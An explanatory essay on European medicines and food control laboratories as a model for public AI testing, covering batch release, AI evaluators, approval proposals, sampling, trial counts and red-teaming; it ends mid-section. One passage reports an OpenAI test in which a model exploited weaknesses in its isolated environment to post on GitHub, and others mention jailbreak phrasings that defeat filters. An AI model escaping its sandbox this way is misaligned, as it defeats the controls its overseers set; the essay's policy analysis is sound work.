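# Medicines and food control as a model for public AI testing, and where the comparison fails

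## How control laboratories and AI evaluators work

A control laboratory is a public laboratory, independent of manufacturers, that tests medicines or food for the authorities. Almost every country in Europe has at least one for medicines, and these laboratories work as a network, following common standards, dividing up the testing and accepting each other's results. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test artificial intelligence. They examine private companies' models, mostly to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. Some people propose that governments pool this work, as European governments have pooled the testing of medicines.

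In laboratory control, someone first sets the requirements for a product. A laboratory then obtains a sample, a small part that represents the whole, tests it and compares the result with the requirements. Based on that comparison, an authority allows the product onto the market, keeps it off or withdraws it. These steps are easiest to see in medicines, where the law specifies most of them.

### The medicines laboratories

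Europe's public medicines laboratories are called Official Medicines Control Laboratories, or OMCLs. Their network dates from 1995. Its secretariat is the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), a body of the Council of Europe, which is an intergovernmental organisation separate from the EU. The EDQM coordinates the yearly testing programmes and arranges for laboratories to audit one another. In March 2025 the network had 68 members from 42 countries, seven of those countries outside Europe (EDQM, 2025).

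The EDQM also publishes the European Pharmacopoeia, a collection of quality standards for medicines. The published specification for one substance or product is called a monograph. These standards are legally binding, as EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories (OMCLs)* explains, and a company that ignores them cannot get permission to sell. The EDQM also supplies reference standards, which are materials with known properties that laboratories use to check their measurements. To find out how much of a drug a tablet contains, a chemist measures the tablet and the reference standard in the same way and compares the readings.

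### One vaccine batch, from authorisation to release

A company that wants to sell a new vaccine in the EU first needs a marketing authorisation, which is based on a large file of evidence about the vaccine's quality, safety and efficacy. The file includes a specification, which lists the tests the product must pass, the methods used and the acceptance limits. Regulators approve the specification along with the vaccine, so the standard for an acceptable vial is set before any are sold.

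The factory then makes the vaccine in batches. A batch is a quantity of product that comes out of one process and should be uniform, so that a few vials can represent the rest. Vaccines and blood products come from living material and vary more than a simple chemical does, so Article 114 of the EU's medicines directive allows an extra check. A member state may have a public laboratory check every batch of such a product before sale, which is called batch release. A state that requires batch release must accept the result from any other member state's laboratory. Catherine Milne of the EDQM summarized the rule as "1 batch – 1 testing – 1 certificate" in her conference slides (Milne (2025), in *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*).

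EDQM's *Human Biologicals (OCABR)*, which sets out the batch release procedure, advises companies to approach a laboratory at least a year before they apply for authorisation, and to arrange a second one so that a breakdown at one does not interrupt supply. The company gives the laboratory its test methods and the special reagents they need. The laboratory has to show that it can run each method properly, but Milne points out that it does not repeat the company's validation of the method.

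When the batch is ready, the company sends samples to one laboratory, with its production records and test results. The laboratory reads the records and runs its own tests, but only on a fixed set of critical properties that experts from the network have agreed in advance, as The European Files reports. For COVID-19 vaccines the list was short. Germany's Paul Ehrlich Institute inspected the contents of the vials by eye, confirmed the identity of the active substance, measured its potency and checked that it was intact, according to *Batch testing as an essential pillar*. For everything else in the specification, the laboratory reviews the manufacturer's figures on paper and relies on them, so batch release is an independent check but well short of a full repeat of the manufacturer's work.

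If the results are satisfactory, the authority issues a certificate, and the company gives a copy to the authority of each country where it will sell the batch. Portugal accepts a certificate from Germany without testing the batch again. If the results are unsatisfactory, the company receives a certificate of non-compliance and may not sell the batch, and all the other members of the batch-release network learn of the result.

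The law allows 60 days for the check, but laboratories usually test while the manufacturer is still running its own tests, so the delay can be much shorter. The first batches of each COVID-19 vaccine received their certificates within days of the vaccine's authorisation. *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release* attributes this to the laboratories having learned the methods and tested batches before authorisation, expecting regulators to approve the specification as it stood.

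Batch release is routine, large-scale work. In 2023 the laboratories evaluated about 11,900 final batches of vaccines and blood products, according to EDQM's *Quality & use of medicines*, and screened about 12,460 pools of plasma, the raw material for many blood products.

Only some laboratories in the wider network can issue these certificates. Batch release binds EU and European Economic Area countries and, under agreements with the EU, Switzerland and Israel (for vaccines only in Israel's case). The United Kingdom's laboratory belongs to the wider network and can join its comparison studies. Membership does not include mutual recognition (one authority's acceptance of another's result without repeating the test), so EU authorities have no duty to accept a British batch certificate.

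### Medicines already on sale

Most medicines never go through official batch release. The maker of an ordinary painkiller tests each batch and releases it on its own responsibility. Public laboratories spot-check products already in pharmacies and warehouses.

The Danish laboratory, for example, has 34 employees and called in 229 different finished products in 2025, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026). A database ranks the candidates by risk, based on factors such as the time since the last check, how much of the medicine people take, complaints from patients and doctors, and earlier findings. The laboratory runs selected tests on the products it picks, typically for appearance, uniformity of weight, the amount of active ingredient and impurities. It also checks labels and paperwork.

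The Danish checks ended as "Not OK" in 61.8% of cases. Most of the faults were in the labelling, and most of the rest were in the documents. None came from a laboratory analysis of an authorised medicine.

Laboratory tests across Europe also find few failures. EDQM reports roughly 1,300 completed testing projects in 2023 on medicines that several countries had authorised jointly. In 3.4% of them, or about 44, at least one result fell outside the specification. A separate programme for medicines with a single EU-wide authorisation scheduled 38 human and six veterinary medicines for testing that year, and had found one result outside the specification by the end of December.

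Laboratories deliberately pick the products that worry them, so these percentages do not measure how often medicines in general are faulty. If anything, a random selection should fail less often. Laboratory testing is also only one of several safeguards, since inspectors visit factories and manufacturers must report defects that they find themselves. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which handles EU-wide authorisations, received 553 reports of suspected defects in 2025 and confirmed 167 of them, according to EMA's *Inspections and compliance*. Companies recalled batches of 11 medicines as a result. None of these recalls fell into the most serious class, which covers defects that threaten life or pose a serious risk to health.

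### Food

Most foods, such as bread and olive oil, are sold without prior government approval, so they have no approved specifications of their own. Instead, the law sets general limits, for example on pesticide residues or lead, and requires labels to be true. Exceptions that do need approval include food additives and genetically modified foods.

A vaccine laboratory checks whether a known product matches its description. A food laboratory more often has to look for something that should not be there, such as a toxin or a banned drug, or for a substitution, such as the horse meat that traders sold as beef across Europe in 2013. Inspectors take food samples from farms, ports or shops, whereas vaccine companies send in their own.

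Medicines laboratories sometimes do similar investigative work. In 2025 the Danish laboratory examined six products it suspected of containing undeclared drugs and found such drugs in four. In a joint project with the country's food authority, it also screened 24 registered sleep supplements for undeclared drugs, including melatonin, and found none. Such screening can miss substances the chemists did not think to look for.

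The EU reference laboratories are at the top of the food control system. The European Commission appoints each of them for a particular field, such as salmonella or pesticide residues. They develop reference methods, supply reference materials, train staff and send identical test items to the national reference laboratories to check whether their results agree. They do little routine testing. The national reference laboratories do much the same for the official laboratories in their own countries, which test the inspectors' samples.

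When an authority finds a problem that could concern its neighbours, it notifies them through the EU's Alert and Cooperation Network, which links the rapid alert system for food and animal feed with channels for investigating breaches of the rules across borders. Authorities sent 10,490 notifications in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to 3tres3's *EU report highlights food safety and animal welfare trends in 2025* (2026). This figure counts reported problems, and we can't calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many samples were tested. The rise could reflect worse food or more diligent reporting.

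### What an AI evaluator tests

Suppose a passenger asks the chat assistant on a railway company's website how to claim a refund for a late train. The website uses an application programming interface (API) to send the question to an AI developer's model, which runs on the developer's servers, and to receive the answer. Anyone with API access can send inputs and receive outputs without having a copy of the model.

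An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer's computers calculate during training. Weights can be copied exactly, like any other file. Most leading developers keep their weights private, but some publish them, and anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models.

The passenger doesn't see the weights or the API. The railway has added instructions (talk only about tickets and travel), a filter against abusive messages and a tool for looking up bookings. The model together with these additions is the deployed system. A law firm could use the same weights with different instructions and tools and get an assistant that behaves quite differently. An evaluator who reports on "the model" therefore has to say whether the test covered the weights, the API or the deployed system.

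An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built it in partnership with the US government's testing centre and ran about 30 leading models through it. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as one that might be dangerous.

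A model can't pass or fail on a percentage like that until someone decides how much ability is too much. The percentage is also a poor measure of what a person could do with the answers. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, the help a model gives a user beyond what the user already knows.

### The public AI evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It is part of the British government's science and technology department, which founded it as a research body rather than a regulator. It tests leading models before and after release, largely through voluntary agreements with developers.

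Its American counterpart has changed names more often. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, so the new name does not refer to machines that surpass humans. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. Unlike a medicines laboratory, it is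 meant to protect its home industry too, by guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure on the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money.

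The centre still publishes some research, although the same story reports that it has stopped. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out in August 2026, and on 24 November the centre issued draft guidance on measuring uplift (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). But GLM-5.3 and the other two Chinese models it assessed in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are all open-weight, so the centre needs no developer's consent to test them. If any reports are missing, they probably concern American companies' models.

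The EU's AI Act allows the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. It also allows the Commission to fine a developer or order a model off the market. These powers make the office more like a medicines authority than the British and American bodies are. But a developer does not need the office's approval before releasing a model, so the Act has no equivalent of the vaccine's marketing authorisation or batch certificate.

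These bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers the choice of tests, the settings evaluators must hold constant to get comparable scores, and elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability before measuring it. Its recommendations are mainly for evaluators outside government, and they do not oblige any member to accept another's result.

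## The argument from medicines and food to AI

People who compare AI models with medicines usually mean one of two things. Some want a rule like the one for new drugs, which a company may not sell until it has convinced a regulator that they are safe and effective. This proposal is often called "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration. Others are thinking of control laboratories, which check whether a product meets an existing requirement.

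Drug approval and control testing are different, though both involve tests and can keep a product off the market. In drug approval, the company runs the trials, and the regulator studies the results to decide whether the drug is acceptable at all. A control laboratory makes its own measurements and assumes that a vial matching the specification is acceptable, so it would pass a harmful drug if the factory had made it correctly.

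In 1937 the American drug company S.E. Massengill developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat. Its own control laboratory cleared the product after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody tested it for toxicity. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts that the product contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze, and that more than 100 people died. An independent laboratory with the same list of tests would have cleared it too. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

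Laboratory control can also exist without approval, as it does for most food. Someone could therefore oppose an FDA for AI without opposing public laboratories for AI.

### The case for approval

In a podcast on 6 October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of the technology behind today's models, called for AI companies to prove that a product is safe before they release it. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he had heard the idea at a closed briefing for US senators and agreed with it. Leading developers test their models before release but mostly decide for themselves whether the results are good enough, and Hinton wants them to have to persuade somebody else.

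The idea has been around for some years. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers of advanced models in a 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A new AI model could do serious harm, and the people it might harm cannot judge the danger for themselves.
2. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else does, and loses money by waiting.
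3. Tests before release can reveal the serious dangers.
4. A regulator can find out who is developing such models and stop them from releasing one without permission.
5. The harm that approval prevents is greater than the benefit that people lose through delay.

If all five claims are true, governments should require approval. President Trump rejects the starting point and has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). People who take the dangers seriously still disagree about whether tests would find them, whether a regulator could enforce the rule, and how harmful delay would be.

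### Where AI fits badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the conditions that make drug approval work also hold for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA.

Under approval regulation, a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Companies take the testing rules seriously because the regulator can refuse approval. Even successful companies do, since the newest drugs earn the most and the same regulator will decide whether they can sell their next one.

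Drug regulators have several advantages. They know what the product is, because it is a particular molecule, and who is testing it, because a company must register a drug before trying it on people. The likely harms are also familiar. For example, researchers have long studied how drugs damage the liver, know how to detect the damage, and can estimate its frequency from trials on many patients. Unapproved drugs are also hard to sell widely when doctors need licences and insurers pay only for listed products.

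The product is harder to define with AI. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning, or connect it to software that lets it take actions. Either change may make the model more dangerous, and a regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval. Such changes also affect the evidence, because regulators may not be able to combine reports from a thousand differently modified assistants as they can reports from a thousand patients who took the same molecule.

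Approval at the point of sale may also come too late. A failed drug on a shelf endangers hardly anyone, but a thief could copy and use an unreleased AI model, and the model could cause trouble inside the company. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that a rule about sales would not have covered, because the model was unreleased. The model had received conflicting instructions, one of which was to post a result on the public site GitHub. Its test environment had no access to the wider internet, so it spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses until it could post there.

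Deciding what to test for is also harder with AI than with medicines. A drug regulator can estimate the probability of liver damage. With AI, people can name some harms but have no basis for estimating how likely they are, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that supervisors ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI evaluators have made the task more manageable by concentrating on a few named dangers, but this does not help with the rest.

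A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it. Harm from AI could spread much further, and someone could use a model permitted in one country to attack computers in another that has refused it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules would matter far more for AI than they do for medicines. A strict regulator in a large market would help somewhat. As Kahn observes, many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on the FDA's decisions, and foreign developers who want American customers would have to follow American rules. Those rules would not bind a foreign government that built a model for its own army.

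Responsibility is also more spread out. The railway's additions to its chat assistant affect how risky the assistant is, but the railway probably knows too little about the underlying model to test it properly. If training becomes cheaper, there may also be many small developers that a regulator has never heard of. The large ones are easier to find, because a frontier model needs so much computing power that the data centre's operator would notice.

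Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies.

Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this proves approval impossible. They worry most about enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for a catastrophe. They point out that drug approval took most of a century to develop, and suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules first, such as a duty to report incidents. That is sensible for harms that a society can survive and study, but, as they acknowledge, the worst harms from AI might leave no chance to apply the lesson.

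### Checking later or earlier

One response is to check the applications rather than the model underneath them. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, brought together experts on the FDA and on AI, and reported that drug regulation fits AI best at the point of use, although the participants did not agree on everything. A program that looks for tumours in chest scans, for example, has one job, and a hospital can count how many tumours it misses. The base model it was built on has no single job, so nobody can list in advance all the ways it might do harm. For base models, the institute thinks financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be more useful.

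This would work well for the chest scans. But someone who uses a base model through its API to plan a cyberattack is not using an application that anyone would have submitted for approval. The approval process would therefore largely miss the dangers that concern the public evaluators most.

*Certified Safe* instead proposes oversight that starts before training. A developer that planned to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission to begin, and would have to predict the model's capabilities. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and plan an experiment for each. The developer could release the model only after it met every requirement. The proposal follows the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs more closely than it follows drug approval.

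Starting early deals with much of the danger before release but does less about unknown harms. The main challenges listed in *Certified Safe* include writing a complete set of requirements and finding reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. Carpenter and Ezell describe roughly the same difficulties.

### The proposals of 2026

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said that certain models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before developers release them, according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Technology companies and other parts of the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Executive Order 14409 made vetting before release voluntary, Newsday reported.

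In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different model in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants AI to have a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Developers would submit frontier models to the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. His rivals also want outside testing, but by different kinds of bodies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a release from the start, like the aviation regulator, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international body like the one for nuclear energy.

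The body Hassabis proposes would run tests itself, so it would resemble a control laboratory more than the FDA does. But it would get most of its money from AI companies, whereas a control laboratory is independent of manufacturers. FINRA's record is not encouraging. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy that advises securities litigators found at least 13 that qualified. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated before the 2008 crisis. It recommends that no AI company's money should go towards defining "safe", though companies could pay for shared testing tools. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*,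 would rather copy Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail.

The administration drafted an order to create a self-regulatory body, but the work stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies then went ahead without the government and hope to launch a standards body by early 2027. At first, that body would lack even the federal supervision in Hassabis's plan.

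The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a much stricter proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys dangerous AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Requiring tests before use could cover models that a developer keeps for itself, which approval at the point of sale would miss.

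### Delay and the largest companies

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, argues that too much caution causes deaths. The FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays in approving this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials have a reason to be slow because the public blames them when a drug kills people but hardly notices deaths caused by delays.

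An AI regulator would probably have the same incentive. The essay's comparison of timescales is weaker. It compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes with the 10 to 15 months a model typically lasts, but those years run from discovery to registration, so they include research and trials as well as the FDA's review. Hassabis's 30 days would be about 7 to 10% of such a model's life, and the delay would be shorter if the review overlapped with the developer's own tests, as it often does for vaccines. But drug trials take years partly because some harms take years to appear, and a month of testing will not find those.

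It is also hard to say how much people lose from a month's delay without knowing what good the model would have done. Drug companies have to show that their products work. The AI Now Institute thinks that AI developers should have to produce similar evidence and that regulators can't weigh benefits against harms without it.

The expense of approval may be a stronger objection. Hinton estimated that convincing the FDA costs around a billion dollars, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Google could afford that, unlike most start-ups and universities. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. Gomez competes with them, but his worry is reasonable. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most small developers, but a newcomer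 would lose the exemption just as it began to catch up with the leaders.

### What laboratory control needs

Laboratory control for AI is easier to justify than giving a regulator a veto over new models. Its supporters need to show only that a public laboratory can find out whether a product meets a stated requirement, and that other authorities can rely on the result. They don't need to foresee every harm. Even the essay against an FDA for AI supports voluntary testing and the development of standards.

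The claim still depends on six conditions, which medicines laboratories can usually take for granted:

1. The sample represents the product, as a few vials do for a batch of vaccine.
2. The product stays the same. A properly stored vial is, until its expiry date, close enough to what the laboratory tested.
3. The laboratory has the power to obtain the product, whether the company has to send it in or an inspector can take it.
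4. There is a limit to compare the result with. A measurement of lead in rice does not settle anything until the law says how much lead is too much.
5. The method measures reliably. Two chemists who test the same tablet should get nearly the same figure, and it should be close to the amount of drug in the tablet.
6. The laboratories can trust one another. If Portugal doubted German results, it would have to test every German-certified batch again.

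A single laboratory could do useful work without the trust of others, but governments could not divide up the testing.

AI models differ from vaccines in many ways, most of them irrelevant. A difference defeats the analogy only if it breaks one of the six conditions and nobody can find another way to meet that condition. Food control, for example, differs from medicines control because laboratories compare bread with general legal limits instead of an approved specification, but the comparison works just as well. Similarities need the same scrutiny. Drugs and AI models can both be dangerous, and powerful companies sell both. These are reasons to want independent tests, but they do not show that the tests would work.

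Several objections to approval are much weaker when applied to public testing. Harm that spreads across borders is compatible with all the conditions, and is if anything a reason for more countries to take part. The Danish laboratory tests medicines that are already in pharmacies, so testing does not have to cause delay. A laboratory can measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without knowing how likely an attack is, although whoever sets the limit will need some idea of the danger.

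Defining the product is just as hard for AI as it is for medicines and food. If a developer or a customer can change a model after the test, the result may no longer apply to what people are using. A single unmet condition can invalidate a result, even if all the others are met. For example, a laboratory with an excellent method and a clear limit learns nothing about a product if the company has sent it a different one.

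## What counts as a sample of an AI model

Under the World Health Organization's guidelines on sampling medicines (WHO 2005), a sample is a portion of a material collected by a defined procedure. Much of that procedure serves to show that the portion came from the product in question. An inspector takes all the units in a sample from one batch, records the batch number, date and place, notes anything abnormal and signs the record. A seal on the container shows whether anyone has opened it since.

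The chain of custody is the record of who has held the sample, from the shelf to the laboratory bench. Without it, a company whose product failed could claim that the laboratory had mixed up the tablets. The US FDA's procedure for its own laboratories, *Chain of Custody* (2019), runs to 21 pages.

For medicines already on sale, inspectors also try to keep the company from choosing which packs are tested. According to EMA's *Sampling and testing*, they take packs from the market and leave vouchers, which the seller exchanges for replacements from the manufacturer.

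Inspectors collect more than the laboratory needs. Under the WHO guidelines, the surplus, called a retention sample, should be enough for at least two more analyses. In food control, Article 35 of Regulation (EU) 2017/625, *Second expert opinion*, gives a business whose goods an authority has tested the right to pay another qualified expert to review the documents. If the business asks, the inspector must also take enough material for a second opinion where feasible, or tell the business that there is too little. Some food spoils before anyone can test it again. The authority must still act promptly against a danger during a dispute.

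### The weights or the deployed system

An AI evaluator could treat the weights, the deployed system or a set of outputs as the sample.

In some ways, weights are easier to handle than tablets. Two tablets from one batch differ slightly, but one exact copy of a model's weights represents all the others. Testing doesn't use weights up, and they don't decay. A laboratory can also confirm which file it has by computing a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the file's whole contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and a good hash function makes it impractical to construct a different file with the same hash. Two laboratories can therefore check whether they have the same model by comparing hashes.

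For an open-weight model, the weights are often the right thing to test. Anyone who downloads them can leave out the developer's instructions and filters, so testing the model through the developer's website would reveal little about what a criminal could do with the weights.

Most people, though, only use a model as part of a deployed system, such as the railway's assistant. If testers examined only the model's weights, they might fail the assistant for an ability that no passenger can use. They would also miss a fault in the booking tool that shows one passenger another's journeys.

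Even without added instructions or tools, the software that runs the weights affects the answers. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports how one open-weight OpenAI model did on a mathematics competition when different companies hosted it. The median score over 32 runs was 93.3% at six of the companies, 80% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so it had probably changed the weights. Azure was using old software that ignored a request for high reasoning effort and ran the model at medium. A hash of the weights would not have revealed this fault. After Microsoft updated the software, the score rose to 93.3%.

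Users of the open-weight Kimi models also complained of odd test scores. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the models' Chinese developer, traces many of these complaints to wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its next word. The company now offers hosts a set of six checks, which together take about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

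*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing hosted models, therefore treats a "served model instance" as the thing under test. It describes an instance by its model family, its version, the numerical precision of its weights, its settings, and the way the API handles features such as tool calls. Precision matters because hosts often round the weights to save memory (quantisation). A description of the railway's assistant would also need to include the instructions, the filter and the tools.

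A list like this serves the same purpose as a batch number. Once the evaluator has fixed everything on it, the deployed system corresponds to the batch and each response to a tablet. A set of outputs is then a sample of that system. Without the list, it is unclear what the outputs are a sample of. The same definition covers tests of bare weights, because an evaluator has to run them in some software with some settings, and those belong on the list too.

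Which system to test depends on what the authority wants to know. To find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, it should test them without safeguards and with good tools. It has to test the railway's filter in place to find out whether the filter works, but a pass on that test doesn't show what a thief could do with the weights.

### How many trials a laboratory needs

Suppose an assistant gives a forbidden answer in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that n independent, randomly chosen conversations contain no such answer is

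(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a small failure rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is about e^(−np). An evaluator who sees no failures can rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence if this chance is 5% or less. That requires n to be at least about 3/p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 conversations, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one failure occurs, the second figure rises to about 47,000.

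A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially strict, since an assistant with ten million conversations a day would still fail 1,000 times a day. A test of 600 questions, the size of the DualChem chemistry test, could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 200, even if the questions were drawn at random from what people ask.

Medicines laboratories need far fewer units. The United States Pharmacopeia's *Uniformity of Dosage Units* (2023), a test shared with its European and Japanese counterparts, starts with ten tablets. If laboratories only counted good and bad tablets, a quarter of the batch could still be bad even if all ten were good.

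Instead, the chemist measures how much drug each tablet contains, as a percentage of the amount on the label. For an ordinary product, the result is an acceptance value:

distance of the average from the range 98.5–101.5% + 2.4 × standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much the tablets differ from one another. If the average is 100% and the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, the acceptance value is 2.4 times 4, or 9.6. The batch passes because this is below the limit of 15. If a batch exceeds the limit, 20 more tablets are tested. The multiplier then falls from 2.4 to 2.0, and none of the 30 tablets may be more than 25% away from a reference value close to the average.

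Measuring the amount of drug in each tablet gives the chemist much more information than counting failures. If the amounts follow a bell curve with that average and standard deviation, a tablet 25% off would be more than six standard deviations from the average, and fewer than one in a billion would be that far off. Ten tablets can support this conclusion because each measurement shows how close a tablet came to the limit.

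The conclusion depends on the bell curve. Holte and Horvat (2012), in *Uniformity of Dosage Units Using Large Sample Sizes*, warn that a small sample gives only an estimate and that a highly variable batch can pass. For example, if one of several filling stations in a factory is faulty, most doses may be right and a minority badly wrong. Under USP's *Applicability of Standards*, a statement that a product meets the standard applies "only to the units tested". Confidence in the rest of the batch comes largely from the company's evidence that its process mixes the powder evenly and from inspectors' checks of the factory's equipment.

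Medicine testers can measure how close a tablet is to failing, and mixing the powder makes the tablets in a batch similar. AI evaluators usually lack both advantages. Many safety tests record only whether an answer was acceptable, not how close the model came to failing. No step in training makes a model's behavior uniform across prompts the way mixing makes a powder uniform. A model that refuses 1,000 differently worded requests for a poison recipe may comply with the next one because it is in verse. Asking the same question 1,000 times mostly measures how much the answers to that question vary at random.

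Holte and Horvat point out that even a good batch of tablets contains a few that are far off, so a company that tests thousands is likely to find one. Under a rule that allowed none, the companies that tested most thoroughly would fail most often. The European Pharmacopoeia now has an alternative test for samples of 100 to 10,000 units, which permits a small number of bad tablets depending on how many the company examined. A limit on harmful answers from AI models would also need to depend on the sample size, because a rule that allows none is lenient over 50 conversations and very hard to meet over 50,000.

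### Users who choose their inputs

The 3/p rule assumes that the evaluator draws conversations at random from those that people will have. This is difficult to do for ordinary users, because the evaluator would need the developer's records of past conversations or a good imitation of them, and the assumption fails for hostile users.

Even a hostile user who learned nothing between attempts would have an advantage. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, making 10,000 attempts gives a 63% chance of at least one success, and making 30,000 gives a 95% chance. An attacker can use the same calculation that reassures the laboratory to decide how long to run a script.

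Real attackers learn which wordings get partial answers, build on those and publish what works. Suppose an odd phrase always defeats the railway's filter, but no ordinary passenger would type it. The laboratory could run 30,000 random conversations and correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, even though the rate would be 100% for anyone who had read about the phrase and used it. A failure rate therefore depends on how the inputs are chosen as well as on the system, whereas the amount of drug in a tablet is the same whoever swallows it.

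The WHO guidelines describe a "selected sample", which an inspector takes from the part of a material likely to have special properties, and an "extreme sample", which is likely to contain spoiled or contaminated material. If one drum in a warehouse has a damp crust, the inspector samples the crust and tests it separately, because mixing it with the rest could hide the problem. AI evaluators do something similar when they hire experts to attack a model, which is called red-teaming.

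A single success by a red team proves that the model has a weakness, just as mould in the crust proves that a loaf is contaminated. Failure to find a weakness is harder to interpret. Nobody can convert "ten experts tried for a week" into the percentage of conversations in which the model would fail, so the laboratory should report the attackers' skill, their tools and the time they spent. Testers rate safes similarly, by how many minutes a safe resists someone with specified tools, and the rating becomes less useful if burglars get better tools.

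A laboratory would need both random trials and red-teaming, because they measure different things. Random trials can estimate how often an assistant gives passengers wrong refund advice. Red-teaming is needed for the dangers that most concern public evaluators, such as help with a weapon, because the person to worry about in those cases almost always chooses the inputs deliberately.

### Checking which model an API serves

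An evaluator with only API access can't compute a hash of the weights. The API returns a model's name with each answer, but Wu and colleagues point out that the name is only the provider's claim. A host can save money by secretly supplying a smaller model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to identify a model from its answers.

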